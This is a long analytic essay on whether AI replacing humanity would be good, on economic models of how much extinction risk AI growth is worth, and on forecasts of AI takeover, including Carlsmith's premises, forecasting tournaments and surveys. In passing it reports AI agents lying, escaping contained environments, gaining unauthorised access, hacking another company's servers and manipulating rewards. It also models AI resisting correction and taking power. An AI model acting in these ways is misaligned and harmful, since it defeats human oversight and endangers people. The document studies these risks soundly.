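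Suppose, hypothetically, that machine lives would be ten times as good as ours if machines had experiences, and that there is a 20 percent chance that they do. Replacing people would then double the value of the future on average, but with an 80 percent chance of losing all of it. Someone who cared only about the average would go ahead at once. People could instead study the question for another century before deciding, since they couldn't bring humanity back if they guessed wrong.

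Kulveit makes a similar case for waiting. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity might reasonably choose some kind of handover. He complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the succession we would get by default is good.

Conscious successors might still lack much of what makes human life worthwhile. Kulveit suspects that some of what people value is too subtle to put into an argument. If so, nobody could fully list what a successor would have to preserve. *Alignment and succession* criticises versions of the case for succession that reduce value to a single quantity, such as entropy or some measure of intelligence, and then maximise it. A commenter agrees but points out that milder versions exist, such as replacing every human with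 a copy of Claude 3 Opus. This avoids the absurdity of maximising entropy, but everyone now alive would still die.

### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Hanson's argument from evolution shows little about what people should want. Natural selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, yet people use contraception without thinking it a mistake. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), on a blog about cultural evolution, disputes the comparison between AIs and descendants. AI systems carry none of our genes. They inherit our writing, as a pupil inherits a teacher's ideas, but few teachers would leave their house to a pupil instead of their children.

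Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of treating it as a hostile tribe. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong about both, which leaves only prejudice to explain the fear. Carlsmith points out that the charge depends on whether they are wrong. The incidents of 2026 give some support to the fear about property, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, although human hackers do the same.

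Patel told Sutton that Nazis were human too, and we would still be concerned about handing power to a generation of them. So people can object to a successor because of its values, whatever it is made of. Patel suggested raising AI as good parents raise children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether everyone can agree on any values. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

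Some partiality also seems harmless. A mother who rescues her own child from a fire before a cleverer child isn't claiming that hers is worth more.

### Consent

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, a condition that limits his view a great deal. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks the main ways to bring about a succession are force and trickery. Even a majority vote might not satisfy Kulveit, because he denies that people alive now have the right to choose extinction for everyone who could live later. To meet Sutton's condition, a succession would probably have to let people opt out and leave them somewhere to live, a choice that the people killed in *AI 2027* did not have.

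Sutton also says that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons, and often none over their own governments. That is a good reason to give them more influence rather than take away what they have.

### A comforting belief

Kulveit mainly examines why the idea spreads. Many AI developers want to think of themselves as good people, but continue their work despite knowing the arguments that it could end in catastrophe. Believing that replacing humanity is a noble achievement removes this conflict and makes becoming obsolete less sad. Kulveit expects the idea to appeal most to people close to AGI development, and its appeal to grow as AGI approaches. Chatbots may spread softer versions, such as talk of a partnership between humans and AI, because characters that claim to be conscious can win users' protection.

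This doesn't show that successionism is false, and Kulveit says he isn't examining whether it is. Comfort could explain the opposite belief just as well, since it is also pleasant to think that humans matter most. Kulveit thinks successionism is a less common way to relieve the tension than believing that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build AGI.

Most public argument about human extinction assumes that it would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, near opposite ends of the debate, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The guests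 on one podcast aren't a representative sample, but economists who study the question also generally assume that extinction would be bad.

### What growth figures leave out

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will change the economy. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank the tasks people do by complexity and assume that machines gradually take on more complex ones. If enough complex work always remains for people, wages can keep rising. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it, output grows quickly but wages collapse. Wages could also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds equipment for them to use.

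In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible paths for living standards that ran from an explosive boom to human extinction. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) drew a similar chart of world GDP per person up to 2050, based on five published studies. They think the estimates differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. They also doubt that growth should be the goal, because extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need.

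To judge whether the boom is worth the risk of extinction, economists have to put a value on being alive. GDP isn't enough, because output can rise sharply while wages collapse, and a machine economy could keep growing after everyone had died.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The best-known comparison is in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) by Charles Jones, whose equation for research also appears in models of self-improving AI. In his simplest model, people run an advanced AI for *T* years. Each year, their consumption grows at a rate *g*, and the AI has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. People survive with probability e^(−*δT*), and if they do, their consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*).

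Running the AI a little longer makes sense while the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. The best time to stop is when

*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It equals *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) · *c*), where *u*(*c*) is a person's wellbeing and *u*′(*c*) is how much one more unit of consumption adds to it. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today.

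Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The ratio *g*/*δ* is then 10, which is more than the current *v* of 6, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money, so *v* rises. They should stop when *v* reaches 10, and how long that takes depends on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

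Under log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For *v* to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

If each doubling of consumption instead adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, and today's consumption is 1, then wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c* and *v* is 7*c* − 1. The value of *v* is 6 today and reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, having run a total risk of about 4 percent. Wellbeing today is already 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth couldn't improve it much.

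If the annual risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5 and the average American shouldn't start in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Poorer people would accept more danger. In the second case, *v* is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, so he should be willing to take the 2 percent risk, although extinction would also kill his richer neighbours.

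### What longer lives change

Extra money matters less as people get richer, but AI might also lengthen their lives. Jones therefore considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In this version of the model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

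| Each doubling of income adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, living to 200 is worth far more than becoming infinitely rich. In the model, dying of cancer and dying in a catastrophe are equally bad for an individual, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other. A tenth of the population dying therefore counts the same as a one in ten chance that everyone does. As Jones acknowledges, many people feel these are different, and they might accept less risk than the table suggests.

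The acceptable risk also depends on the weight given to later generations. Economists usually discount future welfare, counting it for less than present welfare. When Jones discounts it less, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth in the middle row falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the future welfare that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. This strange result arises partly because he adds up everyone's welfare, and longer lives make the population larger. Someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, would have much less reason to accept it.

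Jones leaves out the option of waiting until research has made AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pause is best in certain cases. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls it "a big if" whether society could make a collective decision about AI at all.

### Delayed extinction and the price of safety

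In Jones's models, extinction happens at once or not at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for an AI that turns dangerous later. They assign a probability to each of four events. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), and its goals are misaligned from the start (*p*₃). If its goals are good at first, it may still resist correction when they need to change (*p*₄). The probability of doom, which for them includes permanent disempowerment, is

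*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

With even odds on everything, this comes to 12.5 plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent.

They describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly:

- The AI doesn't care about people at all.
- It pursues too narrow an idea of human welfare, and leaves out something vital such as fresh water.
- Its idea of welfare is too broad and includes something deadly, such as a blissful new drug.
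- Rapid growth has side effects that build up until they kill people.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decisions would slow everything down. In Plan A, by contrast, the economy doubles every year while people are still in charge. If that is possible, people could have much of the wealth without giving up control.

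In the paper's main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, society discounts the future at 3 percent, and the value of extra income falls somewhat faster than under log utility. With these assumptions, an immediate extinction risk is acceptable only below 0.28 percent. Under log utility, the limit would be 45 percent.

The 0.28 percent figure also depends heavily on a technical choice. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and count life at that minimum as worth nothing. Their published results fit only if people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean that an average American could survive on roughly a dollar a year. People so far above the minimum would gain almost nothing from more growth. If they consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a limit of about 9 percent.

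Growiec and Prettner's result on safety spending is more robust. They calculate what share of consumption people should be willing to give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. Under log utility, the share is 87.5 percent for a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and it would still be about 75 percent if people consumed 50 times the minimum. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth people would return to today's living standards in about seven years. Even for a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk 50 years later, they find that people should give up at least 10 percent.

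By one estimate, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has probably grown since, but it is still far below a tenth of the world's consumption. A simpler calculation also suggests that people should be willing to pay a lot to reduce the risk. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years' consumption.

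Complete safety would be worth at most 87.5 percent of consumption, but nobody can provide it. How much governments should spend on safety research depends instead on how much each extra billion dollars would reduce the risk, which Growiec and Prettner don't estimate.

### What the models take as given

Users of both models have to supply the risk of extinction themselves and decide how to value a comfortable life without power. In Jones's model, a future in which people live richly under machines that ignore their wishes counts as a complete success, because only consumption and survival matter. Growiec and Prettner group permanent disempowerment with extinction. Many people would put it somewhere between complete success and extinction.

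Even an AI that cared about people would need to know whose welfare to count. Growiec and Prettner point out that if it maximised total welfare, it might fill the world with people whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare, it might reduce the population through birth control or by killing people. They also doubt that anyone will decide on society's behalf as carefully as their model assumes. A few political leaders and chief executives may make the choice, and their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks.

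Both models give no weight to the welfare of machines, an assumption that successionists dispute. In Jones's second case, life today scores 6 and extinction scores zero. Someone who thought the machines left behind would also score 6 should accept any risk of extinction for the chance of a richer human future. That score depends on whether the machines would have experiences and whether their lives would matter as much as ours, which no growth model can determine.

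## How likely replacement is, and how earlier forecasts fared

Jones's model requires a figure for the risk of extinction. Machines have never taken over before, so this risk can't be calculated from past cases the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Every published probability of replacement is therefore somebody's judgement, even when it is stated precisely.

A single outcome can hardly refute a probability estimate. If one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2046, another gives 0.1 percent, and nothing happens, the result is consistent with both forecasts, because both said catastrophe was unlikely. Researchers normally test forecasters on many questions to see whether the events they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten, but they can't do that for an event that can happen only once.

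### Carlsmith's six premises

The judgement is easier to examine when it is split into parts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave separate probabilities to six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research.

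| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
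| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise a low figure because developers need only a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and they can limit both its abilities and its surroundings. He thought it would be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults. On the fifth premise, he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of the whole world.

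Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. A reader who thought each premise 90 percent likely would get 53 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

The first two premises look nearly certain in late 2026. If both are treated as certain and the other four figures stay the same, the product is about 10 percent. The later premises are harder to update. Carlsmith wrote that people should "sit up straight" if early AI agents lied, broke out of contained environments, got unauthorised access to resources or manipulated their rewards. Agents did all of these in 2026. This behaviour shows how unreliable present training is, which makes the third premise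 more likely. But he also expected such warnings to prompt a response, which would make the fourth less likely.

He doubted that warnings would be enough. More capable systems would misbehave less visibly whether or not they were safer, so a period with few visible problems could mislead everyone. Some developers would also carry on despite the warnings. He pointed out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments still haven't solved global warming.

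### Does multiplying make the answer too small?

Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". If you split an event into enough stages and give each a modest-sounding probability, you can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, multiplying five stages at 80 percent each gives only about a one in three chance.

The multiplication is correct provided that each probability is estimated as if the earlier premises were true, which people find hard to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each of three bad steps has a 90 percent chance in the hard world and a 10 percent chance in the easy one. Considered alone, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the hard world, so the second becomes 82 percent likely, and if both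 happen, the third becomes 89 percent likely. Multiplying these figures gives the correct answer of 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high.

Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about the premises are related in this way. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave their own figures, the answers to 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises were positively correlated. This evidence is weak because there were few reviewers, and it doesn't show that anyone forgot to adjust.

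Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made the same complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and based his estimate on three premises. He gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. However, Carlsmith had also tried a three-premise version, with 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The number of premises therefore can't explain most of the gap between their estimates. Soares agrees that they differ on the substance. Most of his hope rests on people having more time than he expects.

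In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, when one could instead list what has to happen for people to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that required three achievements, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of reaching safety would be only about 50 percent. Someone reluctant to give any step a high probability will thus get a low risk from Carlsmith's list and a high one from Lifland's.

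Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He rewrote the premises as reasons for things to go well and still got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, though he admits he was already used to his own numbers. He calls his risk estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, and would add a percentage point or two for that. But using fewer premises can also hide how much must be true for an argument to hold. He also worries more generally that his picture is "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with already share his concern.

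Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, later assessed the same premises and put the overall risk at 1 percent. They gave the fourth premise 25 percent, the fifth 5 percent and the last 40 percent. The last figure is partly a value judgement, because it depends on whether permanently losing power would ruin the future. Those three figures alone multiply to 0.5 percent, already below the group's overall estimate. A group's typical answers to separate questions can multiply to something different from its typical answer about the whole, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts made by multiplying survey results.

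### What forecasters say when asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute instead rewarded participants for persuading others, for predicting smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Mostly, though, it relied on people with good records to give honest answers.

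The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. The organisers counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, so these estimates do not cover a future in which a billion people live under machine rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. According to the report, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, and neither group moved far towards the other.

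Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader range of harms, the sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong.

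The project recruited its worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and through the effective altruism community, whose members are often worried about AI. Their 20 percent figure therefore reflects the views of worried experts rather than experts in general.

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger population, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe.

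Wording affects dates just as much. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AI forecasting for RAND, note that the median date in this survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Rephrasing a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted a year before.

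The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has since said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

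| Group | Asked in | Event | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts in the follow-up | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
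| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |

### Ten or twenty years

None of the questions in the table is about replacement by the 2030s or 2040s. The tournament's participants made some forecasts for 2030, but most of their figures for existential risk by then were very low. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has given a figure of "more than 10%" for a single decade. That is the relevant timescale, but the figure is one person's view, and he works on the problem because it worries him.

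The longer forecasts can't simply be converted into 20-year ones, because few people expect the risk to be even over time. If the experts' 3 percent were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, about 0.8 percent would fall in any 20-year period. But someone who expected the first superintelligence by 2035, and thought the danger would come with it, would put nearly all of the 3 percent into the first 20 years.

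Another approach is to multiply the chance that AGI arrives by a given date by the chance that it then leads to replacement. On the 2026 panel's figures, AGI has roughly a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050. If it then had a one in ten chance of leading to replacement within a few years, the risk by the early 2050s would be about 4 percent. Someone who was sure that AGI would arrive by 2030 would get 10 percent. Disagreement about dates could therefore change the answer by a factor of two and a half in this example, but the estimates of the two groups in the follow-up study differed by a factor of more than 160. Most of a gap that large must come from disagreement about what AI will do once it arrives.

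### Scoring the tournament

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
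| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts of AI progress may have been more accurate because they expected more progress in everything, not because they understood AI better, so their higher estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily deserve more trust. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the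 experts 0.60 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. They did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that present trends would continue. The choice of questions helped the formulas, since many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

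The Institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose view of the long-term risk to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and those views. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently expect more or less danger than the least accurate quarter.

This gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate. Forecasters who gave a 2.3 percent chance to something AI achieved within three years probably expected dangerous AI to arrive late, if at all. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 percent. Faster progress should raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk this century, but how much depends on whether it was low because they expected slow progress or because they expected people to stay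 in control.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a conference of professional forecasters and published it the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations, and their average answer was 0.47 percent.

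The second group's answer should have been lower, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also one with a suspension. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The story is easier to picture when an invasion explains the suspension, even though the added condition makes it less likely.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes a related problem. When he asked political experts to imagine several possible futures in detail, including some about whether Quebec would leave Canada, they raised their probabilities for so many of them that the total went well past 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas and were good at seeing how each future could happen, were more prone to this than those with one big theory.

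Readers of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake. The exact sequence of a stolen model, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote has almost no chance of happening, and each added detail makes it less likely. A takeover that follows broadly similar steps is far more likely, and that is the probability that matters. Readers who estimate it by how convincing this one story feels will probably get it wrong.

Detailed scenarios are still useful. A scenario with dates and numbers can turn out to be wrong, unlike a vague forecast that AI "may transform society". Writing one also forces the writer to notice missing steps, such as who builds the first million robots. People sometimes answer vague questions badly, too. The forecasters who were asked only about diplomatic relations may have given too low a figure because they hadn't thought of enough reasons for a break, an oversight that a story can correct.

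To guard against the effect Tetlock found, a reader who has spent an hour on *AI 2027* could spend another on a story of slow adoption and another on one of abundance, then assign probabilities that add up to 100 percent. If the reader gives the takeover 40 percent when considering it alone and 15 percent when considering it alongside the others, the second figure is the better one.

### How earlier predictions turned out

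The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but he was wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later analysed 95 predictions about when AI would arrive and found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had failed, as Sarma and colleagues report.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ran out in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has about four years left. His forecast no longer looks absurd, though a few years ago it looked like another failure.

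In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need about ten trillion calculations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would provide this by 2030. Ordinary graphics cards reached that speed in the 2010s, but they didn't produce humanlike intelligence. Predicting the price of computing proved much easier than knowing what that computing would be enough to do. Models that forecast AI from computing power still have this difficulty.

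In *March of the Machines* (1997), the engineer Kevin Warwick imagined a world in 2050 where machines rule and people work for them, but it is too early to judge whether he was right.

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", from August 2021, did much better than these. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described ever larger language models, chatbots for the public and programs that combine many calls to a model to do longer tasks. His forecasts were sometimes too slow. He expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero played it at a human level in 2022. He was also too pessimistic about propaganda. In his story, AI helps split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described.

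The essay's record is impressive, but people remember it because its predictions did well. Many others wrote predictions in 2021 that are now mostly forgotten. The story also stops before AI begins to transform research, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well he can predict an intelligence explosion.

In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its forecasts for 2025. It judged that progress on the quantities it had predicted was, very roughly, 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At a constant 65 percent, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take a little over four years, and the events of December 2027 would happen in spring 2029. This is only a rough guide, because progress in the scenario speeds up. After the grading, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029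 to mid-2028.

Early AI researchers overestimated how fast AI would progress, while participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated it, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI forecasts err on the early side. Every prediction of replacement whose deadline has passed was wrong, but people could not have observed any other result, because nobody would be left to record it if a prediction of extinction had come true.

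### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues think some of the disagreement about AI comes from definitions and much of the rest from three questions. Language models drafted most of their report, and human researchers directed the drafting, checked the facts and corrected some invented citations.

The first crux is whether more computing power and data will be enough to reach AGI, or whether researchers need new methods. The best evidence should be whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike any they have seen. The second crux is how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. This will probably be difficult to settle in advance, because small economic effects today could mean either that AI will spread slowly or that a fast change is just beginning. Users' impressions don't help much. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers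 took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The third crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. The best evidence on this is in the companies' private records.

These cruxes explain disagreements about dates better than disagreements about the probability of replacement, because none of them is about whether AI systems would try to displace people. Someone could expect AGI by 2028, rapid adoption and an intelligence explosion, but give Carlsmith's third premise a probability of only 5 percent. Even if they treated the first two premises as certain and kept his other figures, they would put the risk at just over 1 percent.

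Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure their plans instead of building policy around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and they could treat the early arrival of AGI the same way. Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates weak signals, but they see the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as fairly robust ones.

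They also want forecasters to say how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who hears only that the risk of a takeover is 5 percent can't tell whether chip inspections are worth paying for. If she hears that the risk is 5 percent without inspections and 3 percent with them, she can compare the benefit with the cost, although both risk estimates would be as uncertain as any others here.

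The evidence a government needs before acting depends on the policy. It should act on a dangerous capability as soon as a model has it, even if nobody is selling the model yet. It can wait for measurable job losses before paying for retraining, but it would have to set up the programmes years earlier. Preparing too soon also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and almost any safety spending can seem justified if the imagined disaster is bad enough.

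The report lists signs for governments to watch, but some are already out of date. It places leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part by September 2026. Sarma and colleagues warned that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. They also conceded that if AGI arrives within the one to four years that some company leaders expect, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time.
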